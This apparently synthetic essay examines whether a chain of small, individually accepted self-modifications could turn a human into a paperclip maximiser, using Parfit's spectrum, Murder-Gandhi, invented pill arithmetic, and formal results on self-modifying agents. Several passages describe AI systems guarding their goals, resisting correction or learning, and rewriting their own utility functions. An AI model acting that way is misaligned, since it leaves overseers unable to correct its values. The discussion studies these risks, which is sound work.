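# From a human to a paperclip maximiser by small self-improvements

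## The argument and its premises

Self-modification is a deliberate change that an agent makes to its own abilities, ways of reasoning or values. People already do a little of it, slowly, through training, therapy and drugs. Writers on artificial intelligence have wondered what would happen if someone could do it fast and precisely. In particular, they have asked whether a long series of changes, each of which seemed like an improvement to the person making it, could produce a mind that shared none of her original aims.

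Suppose a woman can edit her own mind. She first removes her tendency to overrate any danger she has just read about, then the low mood that clouds her judgement every winter. Thinking more clearly, she notices that she pays to store her late father's furniture, which she never looks at, and she deletes the attachment. She finds that her loyalty to some old friends rests on who sat near whom at school, so she reduces it until she cares about them only as much as she cares about everyone else. Her love of variety keeps pulling her away from unfinished work, so she weakens it and later removes it. By now she spends most of her time on conflicts among her remaining aims, and the obvious way to save time is to drop the weaker aim whenever two conflict. After some hundreds of edits, she has a very capable mind and a single aim, simple enough to write on a card. She had a reason for each edit,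 but she would have refused that final mind if someone had offered it to her all at once at the start.

In this report, a sequence is the series of edits, a stage is the agent at any one point in it, and a step is the change from one stage to the next. The agent's terminal values, the things it wants for their own sake, differ badly between the first stage and the last. An agent can gain or lose instrumental values, the things it wants only as a means, without harm. For example, a commuter who buys a car loses nothing by no longer wanting a bus pass.

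The stock example of a mind at the far end of such a series of self-improvements is the paperclip maximiser, an agent whose only final goal is more paperclips. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), uses it to argue that great intelligence need not bring human motives. A superintelligence could have paperclips as its sole goal, resist every attempt to alter that goal, and turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It is unclear who thought of the example first. Successive versions of the wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, credit first Bostrom, then conversations between Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then a mailing-list post by Yudkowsky. Paperclips suit the purpose because hardly anyone has feelings about them. According to the entry, maximising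 paperclips would be stupidity for a human because it leaves out life, love and variety, but the maximiser never had those among its goals.

Most of the debate about drift grew up around a proposal for what a powerful AI should aim at. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), suggested that the AI act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", wherever those wishes agree. An AI that follows CEV has to work out what improved versions of people would want, and a series of improvements it simulates could go astray just as a real series could.

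### Where the worry comes from

Yudkowsky acknowledged that anyone who extrapolates far enough may arrive at something "too powerful and alien for your present-day self to comprehend". Alexander Kruel, in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2011), thought the trouble started much sooner, because becoming smarter gradually changes what a person wants. He compared a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a certain grid of cells will eventually go blank. Under other circumstances, he argued, the hunter might have been a vegetarian mathematician, and neither set of values is the one he "really" holds. A reader objected that Kruel had mistaken instrumental goals for terminal ones. On this view, mathematicians pursue such puzzles out of interest or for status, and nothing fundamental has to change between feeding a tribe and proving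 a theorem. If so, the example shows less drift than Kruel supposed. The outcome Kruel expected and feared was an artificial set of values, an equilibrium among agents who all reason with the same tools, rather than a world of paperclips.

The version that later readers cite appeared the following year in *Troubles with CEV Part1*, a LessWrong post that gathered objections from around the web. Its objection 3a, "Small Accretions", compares growing cleverer to growing older. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that what people care about in their own survival is psychological relatedness to some future person, which comes in degrees. Each day makes someone slightly less the person she was years ago. The post suggests that small gains in intelligence may do the same, so that with every step of the extrapolation "one slice of what matterness is lost". What matters might carry over from a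 person to her slightly smarter successor, and from that successor to the next, but not from the original person to the second successor. The objection opens with several questions, including whether the original person would let her extrapolated self vote for her.

The objection is about whether a much smarter descendant of a person may still speak for her. It doesn't mention the paperclip maximiser or perfect rationality. The stronger claim, that the series might end in a perfectly rational agent with no human values, comes from putting Bostrom's example at the end of the post's series. Either worry can arise without the other. A person might keep her memories and manner while her terminal values changed completely, or forget her whole past and still want exactly what she wanted before.

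One commenter replied that not every psychological change involves losing something that matters, least of all a gain in knowledge or rationality. Anyone who tries to reason out what she really wants is already committed to reasoning well, so she has little reason to object if her reasoning improves. This is a good answer to the idea that every increase in intelligence takes away something that matters. It does not rule out that some increases do, or that those look like all the others at the time.

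### The argument in four premises

Put in its strong form, with the maximiser at the end, the argument runs:

1. A path of small changes links a human being to a paperclip maximiser.
2. The agent at each stage would accept the next step.
3. The agents on the way would not appreciate what they lose.
4. No step is identifiably the wrong one.

Therefore a process that follows accepted steps can end where its starting point would never have agreed to go.

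At each stage, the agent accepts the next step according to the values it has then. Write A₀ for the human, A₁ for her first successor, and so on to Aₙ, the maximiser. The second premise is that A₀ accepts A₁, A₁ accepts A₂, and so on. This leaves open whether A₀ would accept Aₙ, because a different agent, with slightly different values, judges each step. Similarly, a patient may trust her doctor, and the doctor may trust an accountant, without the patient trusting the accountant. LessWrong's fable of Murder-Gandhi, a pacifist who sells his reluctance to kill a little at a time, depends on this difference between accepting each step and accepting the end result.

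It seems safe to assume that A₀ would refuse to become Aₙ. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, an imaginary islander who may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but who still would not want anyone to build an AI that tiled the solar system with paperclips. A₀ must also refuse when it fully understands the change, because a person can reject a future self out of ignorance. A bigot might be appalled to learn that he will one day treat foreigners as equals, then change his mind after meeting a few and hearing the case for it. Value drift is therefore a change in terminal values that the agent at the start would not endorse even if it fully understood the change. The paperclip maximiser serves as the end point because almost nobody doubts that becoming one would qualify.

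The conclusion needs only the premise that there is a path on which every step is accepted. The other two premises explain why the usual remedies might fail. If the agents along the path do not appreciate what they lose, none of them will turn back. If no step is identifiably wrong, nobody can write a rule in advance that forbids the bad step and allows the good ones. Someone could therefore reject either of these two premises and still think that drift is possible but easier to catch.

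### Does a path exist?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described a case that comes close to the first premise. He was revising an argument by Bernard Williams about whether people survive the loss of their whole psychology. A surgeon controls a large number of switches, each of which replaces a few of the patient's memories with apparent memories of Napoleon's life and makes his character slightly more like Napoleon's. The patient stays as he was if the surgeon flips none, and has none of his own memories, a complete set of Napoleonic delusions and a character like Napoleon's if the surgeon flips them all. There is a case for every number of switches in between, and each case differs only slightly from its neighbours. Parfit called this range the Psychological Spectrum.

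Parfit asked at which point, if any, the patient ceases to exist. He expected the objection that this is only the paradox of the heap. In that paradox, someone removes sand one grain at a time and, because one grain never makes the difference, has to call even the last grain a heap. Parfit answered that people happily accept borderline cases of heaps and can settle them by decree, for instance by counting ten grains as a heap and nine as none. Few can believe the same about their own survival. Someone who faces an operation in the middle of the range feels that he must either live through it or die.

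In his Combined Spectrum, Parfit altered the body as well. At the far end, scientists destroy the patient's brain and body and build a replica of Greta Garbo at the age of 30 out of new matter. The patient has clearly not survived that. So either there is a sharp line somewhere between two nearly identical cases, which no evidence could locate, or the question "Will it be me?" has no answer in the middle of the range. Parfit chose the second. He added that if we chose where to draw a line, it would have no rational or moral significance, because the cases on either side differ only trivially. Pomona College's *The Combined Spectrum* (2023), a summary for philosophy students, compares the range to red shading into orange, where the only facts partway along are the proportions of red and yellow.

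The drift argument does not need most of this, because it does not depend on whether the last stage is still the same woman. Parfit holds that a patient in the middle of his spectrum could know exactly which traits and memories he would keep, even though the question of whether he would survive had no answer. The woman can likewise know what the last stage would want, and object to that. For the same reason, the standard solution to the heap paradox, which is to decide by decree where the word "heap" applies, does not help her. Decreeing where the woman ends and someone else begins would not change the fact that the last stage is a maximiser.

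The first premise takes from Parfit the assumption that character can vary by small degrees. His reason was that psychological features depend on the states of the brain, and someone who can replace brain cells a few at a time can weaken the connection between two people to any degree. He granted that most of these operations will probably remain impossible, but he regarded that as a merely technical obstacle. His reasoning will not persuade those who think the mind depends on something indivisible, such as a soul, but for everyone else it looks hard to deny that there is some path from one human character to another.

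Parfit's spectrum needs two adjustments before it fits. His cases are alternative operations on the same unaltered patient, but in a sequence each change happens to whoever the last one produced. This is easily fixed by having the surgeon flip one switch a month. The more important difference is that Napoleon and Garbo were human and the maximiser is not, so the intermediate stages have to be working agents somewhere between human and non-human.

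A toy model shows one way to construct the intermediate agents. Suppose a single number H, between 0 and 1, measured how good a situation is by human standards, and let P be the number of paperclips in it. An agent that ranks situations by (1 − t) × H + t × P has purely human values when t is 0 and is a paperclip maximiser when t is 1. Increasing t by 0.001 at a time gets from one to the other in a thousand steps, and every step gives a well-defined agent.

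But the model also shows that a small change in an agent's values can cause a large change in its behaviour. After the very first step, the best possible human world with no paperclips scores 0.999, while the worst possible human world with a thousand paperclips scores 1, so the agent prefers the second. Its behaviour has changed almost completely because H has a ceiling and P has none. With a different scale for paperclips, this change would come later. LessWrong's entry makes a similar point about AI: seemingly small deviations from human values could lose most of what humans value. A series of small changes to the agent's machinery may therefore produce large changes in its behaviour, which someone watching would be more likely to notice than small ones.

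The assumption of a single number H is also generous. Bostrom observed that people have a jumble of competing drives, plans and ideals that vary with their state, and may have no top goal. A realistic path would have to begin with steps that put this jumble in order, as most of the woman's edits in the opening example do.

### From surgery to improvement

Parfit's surgeon alters the patient without asking permission. The first two switches give the patient Napoleon's worse temper and his ability to watch men die without distress, traits hardly anyone would choose. The toy model has the same defect, since a person with purely human values has no reason to give paperclips any weight, even 0.001. Both examples show that a chain of small differences could join two minds, but not why the first mind would want to begin changing.

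We can picture every possible mind as a dot, with a line between any two that differ by one small change. Parfit's considerations suggest that a path of such lines connects humans to the paperclip maximiser. We can then draw an arrow for each change that the agent at one end of a line would accept. Many lines will have no arrow, and some will have an arrow in only one direction, because an agent that has given up an attachment may see no reason to restore it. So even if a path of lines leads from a human to a paperclip maximiser, there may be no path of arrows. If every agent who cares about other people refused any change that would make it care less, no arrow would lead from an agent who cares about other people to one who doesn't, however many lines connected the two groups.

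An argument that drift could really happen must therefore give each stage a reason to move to the next. The best-known attempt is *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong starts with himself, wanting to be more altruistic. The second Armstrong is perfectly altruistic towards humans and somewhat more altruistic towards animals than the first. The third cannot see why humans should count for more and extends equal concern to all sentient creatures. The fourth finds sentience ill-defined and includes every living thing. Viruses make the definition of life unclear too, so the fifth decides to value all worthwhile things, including art and beauty. The sixth cannot say what makes a thing worthwhile, so he values everything. The seventh is distressed that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks,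 and concludes that he should try to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong claimed only that such a drift is possible, and parts of the story are weak evidence even for that. A commenter pointed out that the fifth Armstrong's resolution to value all worthwhile things is circular, since it amounts to valuing whatever is valuable. The commenter thought the first Armstrong would have noticed this, and that a cleverer successor should notice it sooner. The early steps are more plausible, because thoughtful people have argued themselves from concern for humans to concern for all sentient creatures, and many of them regard the change as moral progress.

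Armstrong also differs from the woman in the opening example in that he adds values until he values everything, whereas she removes them until one is left. Neither ends up maximising paperclips. Removing values can only leave one she started with, so she ends up pursuing a human aim without limit, perhaps tidiness or the avoidance of pain. To become a paperclip maximiser, she would need at least one step that adds an alien goal or turns a means into an end in itself, as when a collector forgets why he began to collect, and it is hard to think of a reason she would give for such a step. This weakens the first premise in its literal form, but it is less reassuring than one might hope, because Armstrong's lifeless world contains no paperclips either and he would have rejected it as firmly as a world full of them.

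## Why an agent would guard its values, and how small offers can defeat it

According to the second premise, the agent at each stage would accept the next step. One reason to doubt this is goal preservation, the tendency of an agent to avoid changes to its terminal values because a changed successor would pursue other ends. For example, a father who wants his children to thrive would refuse a drug that made him stop caring about them, even if the drug was pleasant and he would never regret taking it, because he expects that the children would do worse. He only has to care what happens later and see that his successor will affect it, even if he doesn't think his own character is precious.

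### The case for goal preservation

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives" unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Systems that improve themselves would clarify their goals and express them as a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Almost all of them would then protect that function from modification. A later text on Omohundro's website, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot would resist being altered to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. This change is mild, since the robot would still value chess. If it resists even that, an agent could not lose its values through small changes any more easily than through large ones.

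Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made the same argument and called it goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. He applied this only to final goals. He thought the motive could be more basic than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself doesn't need any particular copy to keep running, as long as something with its goals does.

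The woman who edits her own mind would have stopped early if she had reasoned like this. Removing her winter low mood would have passed the test, since it helped with everything she wanted. Reducing her loyalty to her old friends would have failed, because she still cared about them when she made the edit and could have predicted that her successor would do less for them.

Bostrom listed four exceptions. An agent whose goals are visible to others might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, so that others will trust it enough to make deals. Others may also have wishes about what the agent wants, and it could have reason to change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those wishes. The agent may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Finally, it has a reason to delete part of its utility function if that part would affect decisions too rarely to justify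 the resources needed to store and process it.

The last exception doesn't justify the woman's habit of dropping the weaker aim whenever two conflict to save time, although the two are similar. The exception covers values that will almost never make a difference, and an aim that keeps conflicting with other aims makes a difference all the time.

Humans fit the theory less well than the chess robot does. Bostrom observed that people often seem happy to let their final values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are. Someone who doesn't like children much may decide to have a child, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. She may already want to become a person who cares in that way, or she may want the experience of being a parent and accept the change in her values that comes with it. Bostrom added that some people may want to modify a few of their goals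 to make them more consistent, as the woman does. So goal preservation is a barrier, but a lower one for an agent that starts with a human mind.

### What the formal results cover

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At every time step in their model, an agent acts on the world and chooses the policy (the rule for picking actions) or the utility function that it will use at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. The agent can make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, but a guarantee of good behaviour proved under this assumption also covers agents that are less able to modify themselves.

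The three kinds of agent differ in which utility function they use to judge the future and in who they expect will act in it.

A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so its best plan is to adopt a function that gives every situation the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues imagine a general intelligence that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it enter a new utility function. If it is hedonistic, it sets its utility to 1 whatever happens and stops caring about chess. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its score.

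An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts that future as though it would keep following its present policy. It therefore expects self-modification to change nothing, so it is indifferent to whether it modifies itself and may wreck itself by accident.

A realistic agent also judges by its current utility function, and it correctly predicts what its modified successors will do. A realistic chess player that finds the bug leaves it alone, because a successor that is content with any result would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose as well as the first one, judged by the agent's original utility function.

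The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent at some stage chooses optimally by the original values. A successor that would act worse by those values in even one situation that could come up has a lower expected score than one that wouldn't, so the agent does not pick it. The successor is therefore also optimal by the original values, and the same reasoning applies to its next choice. In this case, trust does pass along the chain from A₀ to A₂, because A₁ judges exactly as well as A₀ by A₀'s values.

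Everitt and colleagues called it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since these agents are defined as maximising it. They also pointed out that such an agent resists correction if its utility function was wrong at the start. If its designers meant it to learn its values gradually, it will have an incentive to stop learning. The caution that would have kept the woman's values from drifting would also have kept the bigot of the previous section from ever meeting a foreigner.

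Two of the theorem's assumptions matter a lot for a human who edits herself. One is that the agent knows what each modification does, which Everitt and colleagues hoped later work would relax. The other is that neither the agent's utility nor anything the environment sends back to it depends on the modification itself, so nobody in the model rewards the agent for changing. A change also can't make the agent more capable, because it is already a perfect optimiser. The woman's edits bring her both outside rewards and greater capability, as do most changes anyone would be tempted to make.

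Even within the model, the guarantee is fragile. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, replaced the perfect optimiser with one that falls slightly short, so that its first choice has an expected discounted utility at most ε below the best available. They showed that after t steps the loss can be as large as

ε / γᵗ⁻¹,

up to the limit of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything the agent could have obtained. The reason is discounting. A loss of size δ at step t counts, from the standpoint of the first step, only as γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent can therefore choose a successor that will behave terribly in the distant future, as long as that future counts for less than ε today.

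For example, if γ is 0.99, the agent can obtain at most 100. If ε is 0.01, a ten-thousandth of that maximum, the worst-case loss reaches the full 100 after a little over 900 steps. If γ is 0.9 and ε is again a ten-thousandth of the maximum, a total loss takes fewer than 90 steps.

Errors of knowledge are less dangerous in this model. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function does not get worse with time, because it has no reason to make a change that looks bad by its nearly correct standards. Tětek and colleagues found the same for agents with slightly wrong beliefs about the world or a slightly wrong discount factor. They stressed that their analysis was of the worst case and that not every imperfect agent would do so badly. For the drift argument, the result implies that someone who accepts any edit that seems to do almost no harm, while giving the far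 future almost no weight, has no guarantee about what she will be like after a thousand edits.

### Salib's argument that an AI would refuse

If an agent cannot tell what an improvement will do to its values, it has a reason to decline the improvement. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, applied this to AI. Most accounts of AI risk assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argued that such an AI faces the same problem as the humans who built it: a more capable system may not share its maker's goals. (He allows readers to take an AI's "fears" and "reasons" as metaphors for how it would behave.)

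Salib imagines an AI that was rewarded in training for making paperclips but learned to value bending metal into the shape of a paperclip, because that was how it made them. This AI trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster than bending them, and learns to value casting. More paperclips get made, which is an improvement as measured by the reward, but the first AI would see it as a disaster because hardly any metal is being bent. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own goal among billions of parameters and copy it into the successor, which nobody knew how to do when he wrote.

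In Salib's account, whether an AI would refuse to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and making an improved version share its goals. If it can improve itself before it recognises the risk, it will keep doing so until it notices the risk. If it recognises the risk first, it will wait until it can make an improved version share its goals. Salib thought the second case more likely, because recognising the risk is the easiest of the three and passing on its goals is the hardest.

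The argument is strongest for a large jump to a new and much more capable system, and weaker for modest upgrades. Salib conceded that faster hardware would be a comparatively low-risk improvement, though he suspected that a mind running at enormous speed might acquire new priorities. People already take stimulants, meditate and practise better habits of reasoning without much fear of becoming someone else. A cautious agent could also use what it gained from safe upgrades to examine riskier ones. But in the kind of drift considered here, each step looks modest, so an agent that refuses any alarming change may still accept a thousand such steps.

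### Murder-Gandhi

The best-known story about such a sequence comes from Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, a post on LessWrong. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, as goal preservation predicts, because he does not want people to die and knows that they would if he took it. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by 1%. With 99% of his reluctance left, he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity. He accepts, and is then made the same offer again.

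Gandhi did not forget to guard his values when he took that pill. He judged the change by his present values, as Omohundro and Bostrom say he should, and by those values it was a good bargain. Goal preservation gives an agent a reason not to change its values, but that reason can be outweighed if the change is small enough and the payment large enough.

On reflection, the original Gandhi might decide to stop after five pills, because 95% is the lowest level at which he can be sure of remaining a pacifist. But 95%-Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism, so 90% seems perfectly acceptable to him. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor up to 5% more murderous than himself, they will keep taking pills until Gandhi is killing everyone he meets, even though none of them acts against the values he has at the time.

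### A hundred pills

A worked example with invented numbers shows how much of this depends on the agent's changing values and how much on its short-sightedness.

There are 100 pills, each worth $1 million to whoever takes it, and the first refusal ends the offers. A man who stops after j pills goes on to do some harm, which the original Gandhi values at $150 million × (j/100)². By his values, then, the harm from one pill comes to $15,000, from ten pills to $1.5 million, and from all 100 to $150 million. After k pills, the agent gives harm only 1 − k/100 of the weight that the original gave it. Measured in millions of dollars, the agent at stage k values stopping at stage j at

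j − (1 − k/100) × 0.015 × j².

Suppose first that he considers one pill at a time, comparing "stop now" with "take one more and stop". By the original values, the next pill adds harm worth 0.015 × (2k + 1). The agent at stage k counts this as

(1 − k/100) × 0.015 × (2k + 1).

Each pill does more harm than the last, but his concern about harm falls as he takes them. The product of the two is greatest at k = 50, where it is about 0.76. He therefore never values the harm from the next pill at more than about $760,000, and since each pill pays $1 million, he takes all 100. By his original values, he has gained $100 million and done $150 million of harm, a net loss of $50 million.

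Now suppose that he can foresee what his later selves will choose. The way to find his decision is to start at the end and work backwards. At stage 99 he would certainly take the last pill. Further back, an agent who knows that one more pill leads to all the rest has to compare stopping at k with ending at 100. Going on brings him 100 − k in money, and adds harm that he counts as (1 − k/100) × 0.015 × (100² − k²). Dividing both by 100 − k shows that he goes on only if

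0.00015 × (10,000 − k²) < 1,

which is true when k is 58 or more. At stage 57 it is false, and he refuses. By his own lights, stopping at 57 is worth $36.0 million and ending at 100 is worth $35.5 million. He would quite like the 58th pill by itself, since stopping at 58 would be worth $36.3 million to him. But he knows that the man who has taken 58 pills will take the other 42.

Every earlier agent can see that the series will stop at 57 pills, and each prefers that to stopping sooner. The original Gandhi therefore takes 57 pills and receives $57 million. Subtracting $48.7 million of harm leaves a net gain of about $8.3 million.

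Finally, suppose he can commit to a number of pills before he starts. He picks the j that makes j − 0.015 × j² largest, which is 33.3, so he stops at 33 pills. He receives $33 million and suffers harm of $16.3 million, for a net gain of about $16.7 million.

| How he chooses | Pills taken | Money ($m) | Harm, by the original's values ($m) | Net ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pill at a time | 100 | 100 | 150 | −50 |
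| Foreseeing his later choices | 57 | 57 | 48.7 | +8.3 |
| Binding himself at the start | 33 | 33 | 16.3 | +16.7 |

These results depend on several assumptions, the most important being that the pills change his values. If he kept his original weight on harm, he would refuse the 34th pill even if he decided one pill at a time without foresight, because it is the first whose harm (about $1,005,000) exceeds its price. So he takes the last 67 pills only because his values have changed.

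The offers also work because the harm grows with the square of the number of pills, so the early pills do little harm. If every pill did the same $1.5 million of harm, he would refuse the first. The payments must be large enough too. At $500,000 a pill, even the short-sighted Gandhi refuses the 22nd, because he still cares too much about the harm to go on. A series of small offers succeeds only if each payment outweighs his objection to the next pill, which grows for a while before it fades.

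More generally, perfect foresight in the first agent is enough to rule out any sequence whose outcome he would reject. Gandhi can always refuse the first pill and keep what he has. If he correctly predicts everything that would follow from taking it, he will take it only if he prefers that whole outcome to refusing. To get from a human being to a paperclip maximiser by accepted steps, the argument therefore needs agents who look only at the next step, or who are wrong about what their successors will do.

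Foresight does not get him the best result, though, and the stop at 57 is precarious. At that point he prefers stopping to taking all 100 pills by only about $540,000, so an unexpected bonus of $600,000 for the 58th would lead him to take all 100.

### The self-torturer

An agent can fall into a similar trap even if its values never change. In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week it seems reasonable to take the money. Eventually he is in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

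Quinn called him the self-torturer. Each week he may try out any settings he likes before the dial goes back to where it was, so he does not lack information. Unlike Gandhi, who comes to care less about killing, he cares as much about pain at the end as he did at the start. His preferences do not change, but they are circular. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000.

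The two stories therefore involve different problems. The self-torturer's problem is within a single set of preferences, so making them orderly might cure him. That wouldn't help Gandhi, whose preferences are already orderly at each stage but change with each pill, so he could still take 100 pills. A person who edits her own mind may well have both problems, since she starts with preferences like the self-torturer's and then changes them as she goes.

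Quinn answered that the man should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he will prefer to go one setting further when he reaches it.

### Commitment points

Alexander recommended much the same to Gandhi. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. Gandhi should choose one and turn it into a fence by binding himself not to cross it. He could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give a friend his most valuable possessions and tell the friend to destroy them if he takes a sixth. This commitment lets him keep $5 million and his pacifism, whereas refusing the first pill would mean turning down practically free money.

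An oath may not be enough if Gandhi can later replace it. In the example with 100 pills, the original Gandhi would like to stop at 33. But after 33 pills he gives harm only 67% of its original weight and would rather stop at 50, so he swears a new oath to stop there. At 50 he will prefer to stop at 67, and at 67 he will prefer to take all 100. He believes in commitment points and makes each of these three revisions in good faith, yet he takes every pill, as he would have with no commitment. Alexander noticed the danger, and remarked that 95%-Gandhi would be itching to use the same strategy to hold himself to 90%.

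Leaving valuables with a friend is a better safeguard. If the foresighted agent breaks through the fence at 33, he will end up at 57, which at 33 he values at about $2.3 million more than stopping. A forfeit of $2.5 million is therefore enough to hold him, and he never has to pay it. This works because the pills change his attitude to killing but not to money. In a longer series of edits, the agent might stop caring about what he pledged. If the woman had promised to burn her father's furniture if she ever went too far, the promise would have stopped binding her as soon as she deleted her attachment to it.

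Sometimes an agent can keep to a commitment point without a forfeit. Alexander describes playing a computer game in the evening, meaning to go to bed at midnight. At midnight the next ten minutes of play seem to matter a great deal and ten minutes of sleep very little, so he plays until 12:10, when the same thing happens again, and so on until sunrise. His solution is to compare stopping at midnight with playing all night, rather than with stopping at 12:10, which would always seem better. His theory is that once he has passed midnight, no other stopping point will be credible. The agent at stage 57 makes the same comparison. The agent at 33 can't use it, because if he doesn't stop he will take another 24 pills, which he would like to do.

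People disagree about whether commitment points protect values at all. *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* (2019), a later LessWrong post, recommends them for values that are hard to measure or too long-term to give regular feedback. One example is a rule of stopping work in time to collect the children. Sending someone else would make little difference on any given day, but keeping the rule builds a habit of family dinners, a benefit that a person weighing up only that day would miss. A commenter objected that such a rule only reinforces the position that present values endorse, and leaves the values themselves free to change. A person whose values changed could then be stuck with rules she no longer believes in. The writer replied that people cultivate values by acting on them, so keeping the rule strengthens the value behind it.

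The objection is weaker for drift by self-modification than for family dinners. A limit on pills does hold Gandhi's values in place, since in the story only the pills can change them. The objection is stronger against a rule about behaviour, such as a vow never to harm anyone, because a man who made that vow and then took all 100 pills would no longer see any point in keeping it.

### When the effect of a step is unknown

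An agent with foresight considers the later steps before taking the next one, and so avoids an outcome that he would reject from the start. A commitment point, if it really binds, also lets the first agent choose where to stop, which in the example is worth another $8.4 million to him. Both remedies require the agent to know how much each step will change him. Gandhi knows that each pill takes away exactly 1% of his reluctance, so he can predict how the man at stage 58 will choose, and he can count to 33.

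The woman has no labels, so she knows that an edit will remove her attachment to some furniture, but not what else depended on that attachment. It might have been the source of her patience with other people's keepsakes, or of her habit of ringing her mother on Sundays. A resolution to stop after 33 edits would be arbitrary, because she might have lost almost nothing by the 33rd edit or almost everything by the fourth. She also cannot predict what she will choose after the next edit, because she does not know what she will then want.

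The formal results do not cover her case either. The realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues know what every modification will do. Tětek and colleagues reach the more reassuring finding that errors of knowledge do not compound, but their ignorant agents are wrong only about the outside world and still know exactly which policy they are switching to.

If she has some idea of the risk, she can at least allow for it. Suppose that a few of Gandhi's pills are defective and remove all his reluctance, which by his original values would mean $150 million of harm. If one pill in 100 is defective, the expected harm from the first pill is more than $1.5 million, and he should refuse it. The break-even point is about one in 150. This is the situation Salib has in mind, in which an agent declines an attractive improvement because it can't rule out a disastrous change in its goals. But if Gandhi thinks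 that one pill in 1,000 is defective when the true figure is one in 50, he will start, and he has nearly an even chance of swallowing a defective pill before he reaches his limit of 33. He would then keep his commitment to stop at 33 but would already be willing to murder.

Her remaining option is to refuse every step whose effect on her values she cannot check. This would protect her from drift through self-modification, but she would have to give up nearly every improvement she might want. Some researchers have looked for ways to prove in advance that a modified successor is safe, but nobody can give her such a proof for a course of antidepressants or for having a child. Her values would also keep changing as she got older, even if she refused every such step.

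## What perfect rationality requires and what it leaves open

Gandhi had to be paid to take each pill, whereas the woman edits her own mind without payment, mostly because she wants to think better. If perfect reasoning came with a single simple goal, each improvement in her reasoning would bring her closer to having one, without any outside temptation. Whether perfect reasoning does come with such a goal depends on what "perfectly rational" means.

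### The four axioms

Usually it means having consistent preferences, in a sense that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made exact in the 1940s. They considered preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one entry. Preferences are consistent if they satisfy four axioms:

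1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then mixing the same third lottery into both, in the same proportion, does not change that preference.
4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of Z is small enough, and worse than Y when the chance of X is small enough.

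Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. Such an agent is an expected-utility maximiser, whether or not it ever does the sum. The theorem puts no limit on what can score highly. A miser, a devoted mother and a paperclip maximiser can all satisfy the axioms.

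Some people would still have to change to satisfy the axioms. Suppose a mother would not accept any extra risk to her daughter's life for any amount of money. She violates Continuity. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a study of how language models choose, notes that Continuity rules out lexicographic preferences, which rank one good above another absolutely, as a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B. Few parents have such preferences, since most will drive a child to the shops to save a little money. A mother who did have them could satisfy Continuity by ceasing to care about money at all, or by letting it count for a little, which would make her less single-minded.

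Independence also rules out choices that many people make. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a computer-checked proof of the theorem, names the Allais paradox as the best-known challenge to it. In a common version, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people take the chance of $5 million. The second problem is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in both options, so Independence requires the corresponding choice in each. Someone who chose this way can comply by switching to the gamble in the first problem or to the 11% chance of $1 million in the second, and the axiom does not favour either change.

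### Curing a circle of preferences

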